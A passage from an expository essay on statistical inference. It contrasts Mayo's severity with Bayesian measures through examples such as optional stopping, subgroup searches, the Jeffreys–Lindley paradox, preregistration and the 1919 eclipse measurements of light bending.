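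This is a good argument against such an admissions policy but a weaker one about evidence, because an unfair policy can still predict accurately. Its relevance to evidence depends on what the exam is for. If the exam is meant to credit students for what they have shown they can do, the performance of Isaac's neighbours is irrelevant. Dethier thinks the example will not persuade committed Bayesians, who treat a prior as an input and do not blame the theory for bad inputs.

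### Screening many cases

Mayo accepts that base rates matter in **screening**, where someone applies one policy to many cases. Her example in *Power and Severity* (2019), an excerpt from her book, is airport security. Dangerous items are so rare that most alarms are false, even with a good scanner. Staff therefore search the bags that set off the alarm, and few mistakes get past both checks. A second independent exam would help in the same way in Fewready, raising Isaac's posterior from 0.02 to 0.29 and the severity from 0.95 to 0.9975, so both sides have a reason to recommend it.

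Severity and posterior probability lead to different conclusions when critics treat a scientific hypothesis as a random draw from a pool in which only some hypotheses are true. In 2005, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis used this kind of calculation to argue that most published research findings are false. The pharmacologist David Colquhoun later gave a simple version, in which 10% of the effects that scientists test for are real, and their tests have a type I error probability of 0.05 and a power of 0.8. Of 1,000 tests, 80 will detect a real effect and 45 will give a false positive. So 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36%, are wrong, even if nobody has cherry-picked data.

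The arithmetic is correct, but Mayo asks where the 10% comes from. Colquhoun defines it as the proportion of experiments in a scientist's lifetime that have a real effect to find, and Ioannidis as the proportion of true relationships among those tested in a field. Nobody has a list of those experiments or relationships, and combining or dividing fields can produce very different proportions.

A high base rate can be as misleading as a low one. In 1966, Paul Meehl and David Lykken analysed questionnaires from 57,000 high-school students, covering subjects such as religion, birth order and leisure activities. All 105 relationships they examined were statistically significant, and Meehl insisted that these were real facts about the students. In a field like this, a researcher can search for a correlation that suits a theory and be almost sure that it is real, but this high posterior probability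 does not mean that anyone has tested the theory.

### Does a scientific model have a base rate?

A model has a usable base rate only if it belongs to a definite population of similar models, someone has found out what share of them fail, and the model does not differ from the rest in a way that affects its chance of failure. Large genetic studies can come close to this. They test thousands of genes in the same way, and Mayo agrees that it makes sense to control the proportion of false leads among the genes selected for further study. A thermometer from a production line with a known fault rate also meets the conditions, as does a candidate from an automated search that produces thousands of models, if someone has thoroughly checked a random sample of them.

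General relativity does not meet these conditions. There is no obvious population of theories of gravity from which physicists drew it at random, and they don't know what share of such theories are true. The same is true of a model that a team builds once for a particular purpose. Its developers may know that similar models often failed in the past, but they have to judge how similar those models were to their own.

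The base rate also needs testing. Suppose officials try to measure preparedness in Fewready by giving everyone the exam. If one student in 1,000 is prepared, 5.095% will pass. Almost exactly the same number will pass if nobody is prepared but the exam passes 5.1% of unprepared students instead of 5%. So the officials cannot establish the base rate with this exam unless they know its error rate to well within a tenth of a percentage point. They need a better test, at least for a sample of students. Mayo makes a related point when she says severity is needed to justify the probability model that such priors come from.

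Base rates have limited use in judging scientific models. Anyone who knows what share of a population of models fail must have had a good way of detecting failure. If that method is available for the model in question, it is better to apply it directly. A base rate is most useful when the better test is slow or expensive, as with students whose college results will not arrive for years.

Severe testers can still use background knowledge without turning it into a prior, by treating a result that conflicts with that knowledge as a reason to audit the test. Mayo also worries about what scientists would study if they took screening as their model. Ioannidis recommends large studies for questions where a positive answer is already fairly probable. This advice would have given little encouragement to Stanley Prusiner, who spent decades on the then heretical idea that a protein causes mad cow disease.

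### Adding an unrelated claim

The exam example supports the Bayesians because severity leaves out something relevant, but **irrelevant conjunction**, also called the tacking paradox, is a difficulty for them. Let H be "Isaac is prepared" and J be "the waste water from the Fukushima nuclear plant is safe", with a prior of 0.5 for J. The pass raises the probability of H from 0.001 to about 0.02, and that of "H and J" from 0.0005 to about 0.01, though the exam did not test J.

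This follows from Bayes' theorem for any J that has no bearing on the result x:

$$\frac{P(H\text{ and }J\mid x)}{P(H\text{ and }J)}=\frac{P(x\mid H\text{ and }J)}{P(x)}=\frac{P(x\mid H)}{P(x)}=\frac{P(H\mid x)}{P(H)}$$

So if x makes H more probable, it makes "H and J" more probable by the same factor, which here is 19.6. In 1980, Clark Glymour argued further that if evidence for a claim were also evidence for everything the claim implies, Isaac's pass would be evidence that the water is safe. Most Bayesians reject that premise and hold that the conjunction becomes more probable while the probability of J stays at 0.5.

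The philosophers Branden Fitelson and James Hawthorne add that the conjunction gains less support than H does if we measure support by the Bayes factor, which is 20 for H and 19.8 for "H and J". The difference is small because Isaac is unprepared in nearly all the cases where "H and J" is false. If half the students were prepared, the factor for the conjunction would fall to 2.7. Adding J therefore lowers the Bayes factor very little when H was improbable to begin with, as bold hypotheses often are. The philosopher Patrick Maher thinks no penalty for adding J is needed, because it isn't strange for a conjunction to become more probable when one of its parts does.

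"H and J" does much worse under severity, as did Mayo's conjunction of the bending of starlight with a claim about kuru. "H and J" is false if the water is unsafe, even if Isaac is prepared, and a prepared Isaac is certain to pass. Its severity is therefore zero, compared with 0.95 for H alone. *Induction and Confirmation* (2019), another excerpt from Mayo's book, explains why this matters in practice. If a trial shows that a diabetes drug improves survival, nobody should be able to present it as evidence that the drug improves survival *and* a company's artificial knee works.

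Severity protects better against this abuse, but a score of zero hides that half of the conjunction has passed a good test. People who use severity have to split a compound claim into parts and report on each. Bayesians can do the same and will then find that J has gained nothing, which a report on the conjunction alone would not show.

### Choosing a measure

The posterior is the right guide for a college deciding what to do with the 5,095 students who passed. It shows that admitting them all would be a mistake, but that interviewing them might be worthwhile, since the exam removed 95% of the candidates without losing any prepared ones. The Bayes factor is useful for reporting the result to people who start from different base rates, because each can multiply their own prior odds by 20. Severity is the right measure for judging what the exam could reveal about Isaac.

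Mayo herself says that people can pursue both highly probable and well-tested claims, in different contexts. When a model has no base rate, anyone calculating a posterior has to choose a prior by judgement, and should show how the result changes under other reasonable choices. Severity doesn't require a prior, but it requires knowing how often the test would have passed a bad model, which was given in the exam example.

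## Stopping when the data look good: severity against the Bayes factor

Isaac couldn't change the 5% rate at which the exam in Fewready passed unprepared students, but researchers can change the error rates of their own tests, sometimes without noticing. For example, they might test their data after every batch and stop collecting at the first significant result, which statisticians call **optional stopping**. Severe testers think this weakens the evidence, while people who accept the likelihood principle think it makes no difference.

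Suppose a team compares two treatments that are in fact equally good. After each batch of patients it tests for a difference at the 5% level, and it will announce a difference as soon as one test is significant. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, but the team gives itself many chances. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe set out to calculate how quickly the overall risk grows, since nobody could say whether it became serious only after a very large number of tests. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the figures for normally distributed responses and equally spaced tests:

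| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Five tests nearly triple the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist. The risk grows more slowly after that because each new test reuses all the earlier data, but it approaches 100% if the team keeps testing indefinitely.

If the tenth test is the first significant one, a calculation that ignores the other nine gives the claim that the treatments differ a severity of 0.95. The true figure is 0.81, because if the treatments were equally good, the team would still have announced a difference by the tenth test 19% of the time. The team need not be dishonest to make this mistake. According to *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N*, researchers who are fond of an idea often add a few participants after a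 disappointing pilot study and test again, believing this is a legitimate way to increase power.

Severe testers do not object to early looks at the data if researchers plan them and compensate with a stricter threshold. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes one such calculation, in which ten tests keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5% if each uses a threshold of 1.07%. Other schemes start with a very strict threshold and relax it later. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the protocol for a trial in intensive care, specifies three analyses with thresholds of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%. Compared with a single analysis, this plan increases the number of patients needed only slightly, from 546 to 560.

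### Why the stopping rule drops out of the Bayes factor

Let x be the results from the n patients treated before the team stopped. The probability of getting those results and then stopping has two factors:

$$\Pr(x\text{ and stop at }n;\ \mu)=f(x;\mu)\times s(x)$$

Here μ is the true difference between the treatments, and f(x; μ) is the probability of the results if the team had planned on n patients from the start. The factor s(x) is 1 if the team stops at x under its stopping rule, and 0 otherwise. Because s(x) doesn't depend on μ, it cancels when the probability of the results under one hypothesis is divided by their probability under another. The same results therefore give the same Bayes factor whether the team planned on n patients or stopped at n because the results looked good.

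Bayesians regard this as an advantage. Two teams with identical records have the same evidence, and a reader doesn't have to ask what either would have done if the results had been different. The posterior probabilities are also accurate in the long run under any stopping rule, provided the prior matches how often treatments differ and by how much. For example, if half of all treatment pairs differ, then among the trials that stop with a Bayes factor of 10 for a difference, ten in eleven will have found a real one, however often the teams checked their data.

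That guarantee holds on average over the prior, but severe testers want one that holds when the treatments are equally good. Mayo quotes Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage, who defended the Bayesian position in 1963 but granted that a persistent researcher will eventually reject any true null hypothesis. Armitage had already pointed out that some Bayesians face the same problem. If the prior spreads probability evenly over all values of μ, a result two standard errors from zero puts zero in the tail of the posterior distribution. A Bayesian who keeps collecting data until such a result appears will end up nearly certain that one treatment is better, even when the two are equally good.

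Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a mathematical psychologist, wrote in 2007 that some people feel optional stopping is cheating, but that mathematical analysis contradicts this feeling. Mayo replies that the analysis starts from a measure of evidence that obeys the likelihood principle, which is the point in dispute. Mayo (2024) also says in her slides that after this kind of stopping, nobody can claim that the single trial at hand did a good job of avoiding misinterpretation.

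The algebra is correct, so the disagreement is over what a reader wants from the result. A reader with a defensible prior can use the Bayes factor and ignore the stopping rule, but one who wants to know whether this trial would have exposed the absence of a difference needs to know how many times the researchers looked at the data, which the patient data don't show.

### Searching a failed trial for a benefit

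A researcher can also keep the data fixed and vary the hypothesis. In Mayo's blog post *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing*, a company tests a drug for a fatal lung disease and finds no more benefit than chance would produce. The chief executive tells the analysts to divide the patients by sex, employment history and so on until some group shows a benefit, and to try other measures of lung function if none does.

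Suppose the analysts test 20 separate groups at the 5% level and the drug helps none of them. The probability that at least one group shows a significant benefit is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The claim that the drug helps the group with the best result therefore has a severity of 0.36, although its Bayes factor is the same as if the company had named that group before the trial.

The usual Bayesian remedy is to give a claim like this a low prior, so that it stays improbable even after a large Bayes factor. Mayo replies, as with the trick pack of cards, that the problem is the test, not the plausibility of the hypothesis. The drug might help that group, and other data might show it, but the search would still be poor evidence because it would probably have found a group that seemed to benefit even if the drug didn't work. She adds that lowering a prior *because* of the search conflicts with Bayesian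 principles. The Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley asked why anyone's knowledge of a quantity should depend on the experiment used to measure it.

A better Bayesian remedy is to analyse the whole search. The alternative hypothesis is then that the drug helps exactly one of the 20 groups, with each group equally likely to be the one. The Bayes factor for this hypothesis is the average of the 20 separate factors. If the winning group has a factor of 20 and the other 19 average 0.5, the result is about 1.5, which is hardly any evidence. This method needs no adjustment to suit the result, but the analyst must have the data for every group the company examined, which a severe tester would also ask for.

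Searching the data for a hypothesis sometimes does little harm. *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), Mayo's first book on severe testing, quotes the philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz, who complained that orthodox textbooks condemn shopping for significance but are ambivalent about whether researchers must always name their hypotheses in advance. Mayo thinks the answer depends on how the search affects the error probability, and DNA matching is one of her examples. Suppose police compare a sample with 10,000 profiles, and each unrelated person has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching. The search then has only about a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a coincidental match. The police found their hypothesis in the data, as the drug company did, but their procedure would very rarely have produced a match if the true source was not on file.

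### A Bayesian account of severity

Van Dongen and colleagues, whose objection to the water-plant calculation appeared earlier, accept that the Bayes factor is the same whether or not the test was severe. They think severity matters earlier, when researchers choose their hypotheses and design the experiment. A hypothesis that makes specific predictions takes a bigger risk, so testing it should yield more evidence one way or the other. They measure this by the expected absolute log Bayes factor:

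$$E\big[\,|\log \text{BF}|\,\big]=\int p(y)\,\big|\log \text{BF}(y)\big|\,dy$$

The formula averages how far the Bayes factor is from 1, in either direction, over every result y that the experiment could produce. The weight p(y) is the probability of y before the experiment, averaged over both hypotheses. If the hypotheses predict much the same results, the average distance is close to zero and the experiment is hardly worth running.

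The example is a fictitious trial of two treatments for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. Treatment A is psychotherapy, and treatment B is the same psychotherapy with the drug MDMA. Under the background model, each treatment's success rate is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. A vague hypothesis, that A's rate is below 0.5 and B's is above 0.5, covers 25% of the possible pairs of rates. A specific hypothesis, that A's rate is between 0.2 and 0.3 and B's is between 0.7 and 0.8, covers 1%.

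The Bayes factor for either hypothesis against the background model is the share of probability it has after the data divided by its share before. Suppose four patients receive each treatment, and it works for one patient on A and three on B. The vague hypothesis's share rises from 25% to 66%, a factor of 2.64. It could never exceed 4, because no share can exceed 100%. The specific hypothesis has a ceiling of 100. In the table, a quarter of the patients on A and three quarters of those on B recover:

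| Hypothesis | Patients per treatment | Bayes factor | Expected absolute log Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4 | 2.64 | 1.25 |
| Specific | 4 | 4.37 | 1.61 |
| Vague | 20 | 3.89 | 3.14 |
| Specific | 20 | 16.53 | 6.32 |

With these results, the specific hypothesis gains more support from eight patients than the vague one gains from 40. It can also lose more support. If half the patients in both groups of 20 recovered, the vague hypothesis would have a Bayes factor of exactly 1, while the specific one would have a Bayes factor of about 1/15.

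Van Dongen and colleagues add a form of error control. Before collecting data, researchers can calculate how often a design will give misleading evidence, meaning a Bayes factor that favours the wrong hypothesis by more than a chosen threshold. Their example compares no effect with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. With 36 people in each group, the experiment wrongly favours "no effect" 9.6% of the time when the effect is real, and is inconclusive 55.1% of the time. With 190 in each group, these figures fall to 0.2% and 1%. They propose that data are evidence for a claim if and only if the Bayes factor is high enough and the design had a low probability of giving misleading evidence for the claim, assuming its competitor is true.

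### Mayo's reply

Mayo's 2025 paper answers that this differs from severity in two ways. First, it uses the phrase "assuming its competitor is true" where the severity requirement uses "were the claim false". This invites the fallacy of non-exhaustive contrastivism, in which a claim gets credit for beating one poor rival. If 30% of the observed swans are white, the Bayes factor for "90% are white" over "all are black" is infinite, even though the observations count against 90%.

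The veterans' trial has a milder version of this problem. A Bayes factor of 16.53 counts as strong evidence on the scale that van Dongen and colleagues use. But within the background model, the probability of the specific hypothesis has risen only from 1% to 16.5%, so the success rates probably lie outside its ranges. Someone who gave it even odds against the background model at the start, though, would now be 94% sure of it. Severity ranks the two hypotheses in the opposite order from the Bayes factor. With five recoveries among 20 patients, "A's rate is below 0.5" passes with severity 0.98, while "A's rate is below 0.3" passes with only 0.58, because 20 patients are too few to tell a rate of 0.25 from one of 0.35.

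The second difference is that the error rates have no effect once the data are collected. Van Dongen and colleagues say that the evidence is the same after a severe test as after a lax one, so Mayo argues that they cannot also require a low error rate for evidence. Suppose someone sees the veterans' results and then draws a range 0.1 wide around each observed success rate. With 20 patients per treatment, this gives a Bayes factor above 12 for *any* set of results, so the claim cannot fail. If the ranges are 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.8, the factor is 16.53, the same as for someone who predicted those ranges in advance.

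The proposal is still useful for planning experiments, since one with a 55% chance of an inconclusive result is a poor use of patients. Its problem is the words "if and only if". Van Dongen and colleagues could drop them and say that severity is a property of designs, or keep them and give up the likelihood principle. Mayo recommends that they report the severity of each claim alongside its Bayes factor.

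They do not appear to have published a reply as of October 2026. Stan Young says in a comment under *My BJPS paper*, Mayo's announcement of the article, that neither p-values nor Bayes factors account for multiple testing on their own, so analysts have to adjust for it whichever method they use.

### A limit on misleading evidence

Some error control does survive without any attention to the stopping rule. If H₀ is true, the probability that the data favour H₁ over it by a factor of c or more is at most 1/c. The proof takes one line. Add up the probabilities of all the results with a Bayes factor of at least c:

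$$\Pr(\text{BF}_{10}\ge c;\ H_0)=\sum_{\text{BF}_{10}(x)\ge c} p(x;H_0)\ \le\ \frac1c\sum_{\text{BF}_{10}(x)\ge c} p(x;H_1)\ \le\ \frac1c$$

Any result with a Bayes factor of at least c in favour of H₁ is at most 1/c as probable under H₀ as under H₁. The probabilities of all such results add up to at most 1 under H₁, so they add up to at most 1/c under H₀. The results can be sequences of different lengths, so this limit also covers a team that stops whenever it likes. If the treatments are equally good, a team that waits for a factor of 20 in favour of one particular difference, chosen in advance, will get it at most 5% of the time.

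The limit no longer holds if the team chooses the alternative after seeing the data. Suppose the team always compares "no difference" with the difference that fits the data best. A result z standard errors from zero then has a Bayes factor of exp(z²/2), which is 6.8 for a result just significant at the 5% level. The limit on the probability of reaching 6.8 would be 15%. But the team reaches 6.8 whenever a result is significant, and the probability of that is 19% within ten tests and 53% within 1,000, as the table of repeated tests shows. The limit also offers no protection if H₀ and H₁ are both false, as with the swans.

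Mayo also says that the limit on misleading evidence fails for composite hypotheses, which cover a range of values. That is too broad for evidence against H₀. If H₀ is a single value and H₁ is an average over many values with weights set in advance, H₁ still gives every result a definite probability, so the proof still works. The limit on misleading evidence *for* H₀ is weaker, because it holds only on average over H₁'s weights. The risk can be far higher for a particular value within H₁.

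### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

The water plant can show how much higher. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the mean temperature is *exactly* 150 degrees, with a prior of 0.5. The alternative gets the other 0.5, spread in a bell curve around 150 with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. Mayo calls this a "spike and smear" prior. Harold Jeffreys introduced the spike so that a well-tested universal law could have a posterior above zero. Individual readings also have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so the Bayes factor for the null hypothesis is

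$$\text{BF}_{01}=\sqrt{1+n}\ \exp\!\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}\right)$$

where n is the number of readings and z is the distance of their average from 150 in standard errors. In every row of the table, z is 2 and the p-value, counting deviations in both directions, is 0.046:

| Readings | Average (°F) | Bayes factor for "exactly 150" | Posterior of "exactly 150" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 156.3 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
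| 100 | 152 | 1.4 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 150.2 | 13.5 | 0.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 150.02 | 135 | 0.99 |

A significance test rejects "exactly 150" in every row, yet with enough readings the same p-value goes with a Bayes factor strongly in favor of "exactly 150". This is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, and it arises because the alternative spreads its probability over many temperatures. With 10,000 readings, the temperatures that fit the data well are within a few tenths of a degree of 150.2, but the alternative puts only 1.6% of its probability between 150 and 150.4. Nearly all the rest is on temperatures that the readings have ruled out.

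The analyst chooses the spread of the prior, and a different choice can reverse the conclusion. If the bell curve's standard deviation is 0.2 degrees instead of 10, the same 10,000 readings favour the alternative by a factor of 2.2. They favour the best-fitting alternative, 150.2 degrees, by a factor of 7.4. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) proves that changing the scale of the prior can overturn a conclusion.

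Mayo objects that the spike makes it too easy for the null hypothesis to survive. If the water is at 150.2 degrees, 10,000 readings will favour "exactly 150" by a factor of more than 3 about 74% of the time. This can exceed the limit of 1/c, here 33%, because that limit applies only to the average over the smear.

The spike also protects the null hypothesis from optional stopping. To reach a factor of 20 against "exactly 150", the average must be 3.3 standard errors away with 100 readings and 3.9 with 10,000. Because the required distance grows as the data accumulate, an inspector cannot simply keep taking readings until the average reaches it. The drawback is a growing tolerance for departures that are small but significant by the usual standard.

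For the water plant, the paradox comes mostly from asking a poor question. No inspector cares whether the mean is 150 or 150.2, and there is no reason to put half of the prior probability on *exactly* 150. Edwards, Lindman and Savage thought that a sharp null hypothesis should get such a test only if it deserves special initial credence. The severity calculation assesses the size of the difference. After 10,000 readings, "above 150" and "at most 150.4" both have a severity of 0.977. A Bayesian who estimated the temperature without such a spike in the prior would reach much the same conclusion. A spike makes more sense for a physical law that predicts an exact value, and in that case the two methods can still disagree.

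### Bayesian models that researchers try to break

Some Bayesians avoid Bayes factors altogether. The statistician Andrew Gelman objects that Bayes factors force a choice among a few discrete models. He and Cosma Shalizi proposed that researchers instead fit a model by Bayesian methods, try to falsify it, and modify it where it fails. The psychologist Brian Haig summarises their proposal in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (Gelman, Haig and colleagues 2019).

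A common way to do this is to simulate new data from the fitted model and see whether the real data would be unusual among them. The water-plant inspectors checked independence in much the same way, but they shuffled the real readings instead of simulating new ones.

This check uses data that could have occurred but did not, so it departs from the likelihood principle. According to Haig, Gelman regards his approach as essentially error-statistical, although he also calls it underdeveloped. Researchers still have to ask how large a fault the check would have caught, as with the shuffling, and Gelman and Shalizi's method allows them to ask this.

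### Does preregistration reveal severity?

If severity depends on how many looks or subgroups a team tried, readers need a way to find out how many there were. Researchers can provide one through **preregistration**, which means publishing a time-stamped plan of their hypotheses, methods and analyses before they start. The psychologist Daniël Lakens defends the practice by arguing that it lets others judge how severe a test was. If a plan lists three independent tests at the 5% level and the report mentions only the significant one, a reader can work out that the chance of at least one false positive was 14%, and that the minimum severity was 0.86 instead of 0.95.

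Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, accepts that preregistration helps readers evaluate Mayo's kind of severity if the researchers follow their plan exactly, but denies that it helps with Popper's. One of Popper's measures was the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge, divided by its probability given background knowledge alone. The hypothesis, evidence and background knowledge are all public, and the ratio is the same whether a researcher predicted the result or ran twenty tests and reported one, so a preregistered plan does not affect it. Popper relied on other scientists to expose a biased researcher's mistakes.

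Rubin also disputes the 14%. He says that if a report makes a claim about one hypothesis, the relevant error rate is that of the test of that hypothesis, which is 5% whatever else the researcher tested. This is correct for a reader who had already picked out that hypothesis. But most readers hear about it only because it was the one that came out significant, and for them the number of unreported tests matters a great deal.

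Rubin's argument about deviations is harder to answer. Advocates of preregistration often call it "a plan, not a prison". A researcher who planned to use Student's t-test, which assumes that two groups have equal variance, may find that they don't and switch to Welch's version, which doesn't need that assumption. The switch is sensible, but the procedure now includes two possible tests, and other samples would have prompted other changes that nobody foresaw. Since no one can list all these changes, Rubin concludes that no one can calculate the error rate, and that a plan that allows them is no more informative about severity than no plan.

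The last step goes too far. A procedure that chooses between two tests, each with a true error rate of 5%, cannot produce a false positive more than 10% of the time, however it chooses. Readers need the plan to tell a switch from one t-test to another from a search through 20 subgroups. It shows them which changes the researchers made, so they can ask how much each could matter. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by specifying fallback analyses in advance, or by preregistering computer code that carries out the whole analysis. For optional stopping, the plan only has to give the number of looks at the data and the threshold at each, as the intensive-care protocol did.

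## The 1919 eclipse: models of data, experiment and theory

British astronomers photographed the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919 from Sobral in Brazil and from Principe, an island off West Africa, to find out whether the Sun bends starlight by the amount that Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. Cloud and an overheated mirror disrupted their plans, and afterwards they had to decide which photographs to trust. People still argue about their decision.

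The inspectors at the water plant could compare readings in degrees with a limit in degrees. Einstein's theory describes the curvature of spacetime, but the astronomers had images of stars on glass plates. A theory can never be compared directly with raw observations, so someone had to work out the steps connecting the plates to the theory before it could be tested.

### Suppes's hierarchy of models

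Philosophers used to describe those steps very simply, treating a theory as an abstract calculus plus rules that gave its terms an empirical meaning. In *The Structure of Theories and the Analysis of Data*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes recalls complaining that this picture was unrealistically simple. His alternative, set out in *Models of Data* (1962), is a hierarchy of models between a theory and the laboratory.

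His example is an experiment on learning. On each of 600 trials, a subject presses one of two keys, and a light above one of the keys then shows which response the experimenter is rewarding. The theory holds that if a response has probability p and is rewarded, its probability on the next trial rises to (1 − θ)p + θ, where θ is a learning rate. The theory describes infinite sequences of trials and relies on θ, which nobody can observe, while the experiment produces only finite lists of presses and lights, say 40 of them.

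Before using the lists to estimate θ, the experimenter has to check that they meet the calculation's assumptions. Suppose the light should reward the left key at random, 60% of the time. Some experimenters instead arranged for it to reward exactly six of every ten left presses. A random schedule would do this in ten successive blocks only about once in a million times, so these lists violate the assumption of randomness. Anyone can discover this without knowing whether the theory of learning is right. Suppes held as a general principle that the criteria for an acceptable data model do not depend on the theory under test.

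Suppes was mostly interested in the logical differences between the levels. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, Mayo used the hierarchy to work out where errors can enter and who should look for them. The table combines their versions and applies them to the eclipse.

| Level | Question | Possible error | In the eclipse test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical model | Which part of the theory can this test probe? | Crediting the whole theory with the success of one part | Does the Sun's gravity bend light by Einstein's amount? |
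| Experimental model | What results would the experiment give under each answer? | Overlooking another cause of the same result | How far would each theory shift the stars? |
| Data model | What estimate do the records give, and with what error? | Wrong corrections, selective exclusion or too small an error | What deflection do the plates give? |
| Experimental design | How can the records be collected so that faults will show? | No suitable comparison | Photographs of the same stars at night, and of other stars |
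| Background conditions | Is anything else interfering? | A disturbance that no model includes | Cloud, wind and heat |

Researchers link the levels by checking that the data satisfy the assumptions made about them. For example, if an experimental model assumes independent errors, researchers have to use the data model to show that the errors are close enough to independent.

### From curved spacetime to one number

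General relativity predicts that a star seen at the edge of the Sun will appear 1.75 arcseconds further from the Sun than usual. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. If light instead falls towards the Sun as ordinary matter does under Newton's law, the shift is 0.87 arcseconds. Einstein had calculated the smaller value in 1911, before he finished his theory. Physics Today's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* explains that this value can still fairly be called Newtonian, because the astronomer Johann Georg von Soldner had published a similar one in 1804 using only Newtonian physics. The third possibility was that gravity does not affect light at all.

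Dyson, Eddington and Davidson (1920), in *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field*, presented the test as a choice between these three values. Mayo turns it into a test of a single parameter, λ, the deflection at the Sun's edge. The null hypothesis is that λ is at most 0.87 and the alternative is that it is greater, so together they cover every possible value. Comparing only 0.87 with 1.75 would have risked the fallacy of non-exhaustive contrastivism, since a true deflection of 2.5 would also be closer to Einstein's value than to Newton's.

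Mayo separates three questions that people often treat as one. Is there a deflection of about the size Einstein predicted? Does the Sun's gravity cause it in the way he described? Is general relativity an adequate theory of gravity as a whole? The statistical test addresses only the first question.

The astronomers were cautious about general relativity as a whole. The theory also predicts that the Sun's gravity shifts lines in its spectrum towards the red, and in 1919 the best measurements, by Charles St John, did not show this shift. Dyson and colleagues wrote that if his result stood, the theory would need considerable modification, but Einstein's law would still give the right deflection for light.

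### From star positions to an estimate

The astronomers needed pictures of the same stars with and without the Sun among them. The Sobral team photographed the eclipse, stayed in Brazil, and photographed the same stars before dawn in July. The closest star they could measure was about two solar radii from the Sun's centre, where Einstein's theory predicts a shift of 0.88 arcseconds and Newton's half that. On the plates from their smaller, 4-inch telescope, the difference between the two predictions was about a hundredth of a millimetre.

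Almost anything else that differs between two photographs will also move the images by that much. Dyson and colleagues therefore fitted these equations to the measured differences in position:

$$D_x = ax+by+c+\alpha E_x \qquad D_y = dx+ey+f+\alpha E_y$$

D is how far a star at position (x, y) has moved between the two plates. The constants c and f allow for plates that are not lined up, b and d mainly for a rotation of one against the other, and a and e for a change of scale. E is the pattern of shifts that gravity should produce, and α is the size of the effect. With seven stars, each direction has seven equations and four unknowns. The astronomers solved them by least squares, choosing the values that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

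For the 4-inch telescope, the deflection α was 0.625 arcseconds at 50 arcminutes from the Sun's centre. Under both theories, the deflection is inversely proportional to this distance. The Sun's radius was 15.8 arcminutes, so the deflection at the Sun's edge is 0.625 × 50/15.8, or 1.98 arcseconds.

The hardest part of this calculation is separating the effect of gravity from a change in the image's scale, because both move stars outwards. A larger scale most affects the stars that appear farthest from the Sun, while gravity most affects those that appear closest to it. Poor images make it easy to mistake part of one effect for the other.

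Arthur Eddington, who led the Principe expedition, could not wait months for the eclipse stars to reach the right position in the night sky, so he compared his plates with some that a colleague had taken at Oxford. He also had photographs from both places of a second group of stars, around Arcturus. If the telescope or its journey had caused the displacement, these check plates would have shown it too, but they showed nothing comparable. He also used them to find the scale of the telescope at Principe, so he did not have to estimate it from the eclipse plates. He calculated that knowing the scale increased the largest relative shift he had to measure from 0.67 to 1.2 arcseconds.

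### The results

| Instrument | Plates used | Deflection at the edge (arcseconds) | Probable error | Standard error | Severity of "λ is above 0.87" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 7 | 1.98 | 0.12 | 0.18 | Almost 1 |
| Principe, astrographic | 2 | 1.61 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Sobral, astrographic | 16 | 0.93 | Not given | | |

An astrographic telescope has a wide field of view. The probable error was the usual measure of uncertainty at the time. Half of all measurements should fall within one probable error of the truth, so it is about two thirds of a standard error.

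The 4-inch result is more than six standard errors above the Newtonian value. The claim that the deflection λ is above 1.5 arcseconds passes with a severity of 0.996, but the claim that λ is at most 2 arcseconds passes with only 0.54. The result was therefore very good evidence that light bends much more than the Newtonian value, but rather poor evidence that it bends by exactly Einstein's figure of 1.75 arcseconds. Mayo notes that no eclipse ever gave a precise value, which came only with radio astronomy.

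The 4-inch plates had passed some further checks. They gave similar estimates in the two directions on the sky, 2.06 and 1.94 arcseconds, and the shifts of individual stars decreased with distance from the Sun roughly as Einstein predicted. The nearest star shifted by 1.02 arcseconds and the furthest by 0.20, against predictions of 0.88 and 0.32. A change of scale would have made the shifts increase with distance.

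At Principe, cloud ruined most of the 16 plates, and only two showed enough stars for a trustworthy result. Mayo reports that the statistician George Barnard used this case to make a point about error probabilities. He said that anyone who claimed a smaller standard error because a repeat expedition would probably have better weather would be laughed at. The relevant error is that of the two cloudy plates Eddington actually had, just as a man with a broken radiation meter cannot rely on the accuracy of the meter he usually uses.

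### The blurred plates

The third result appears to confirm Newton's prediction. The scatter between its 16 plates implies a standard error of only about 0.12 arcseconds, which would put Einstein's value nearly seven standard errors away. Weighting all three results by their apparent precision gives an average of 1.27 arcseconds, roughly midway between the two predictions. So the astronomers' conclusion depended on their decision to give the Sobral astrographic plates very little weight.

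Averaging the results would also have been wrong. The two Sobral telescopes photographed the same stars from the same place at the same time, yet their results differ by nearly five standard errors. At least one must have had a fault that affected all its plates alike, like the water plant thermometer that was always wrong by the same amount.

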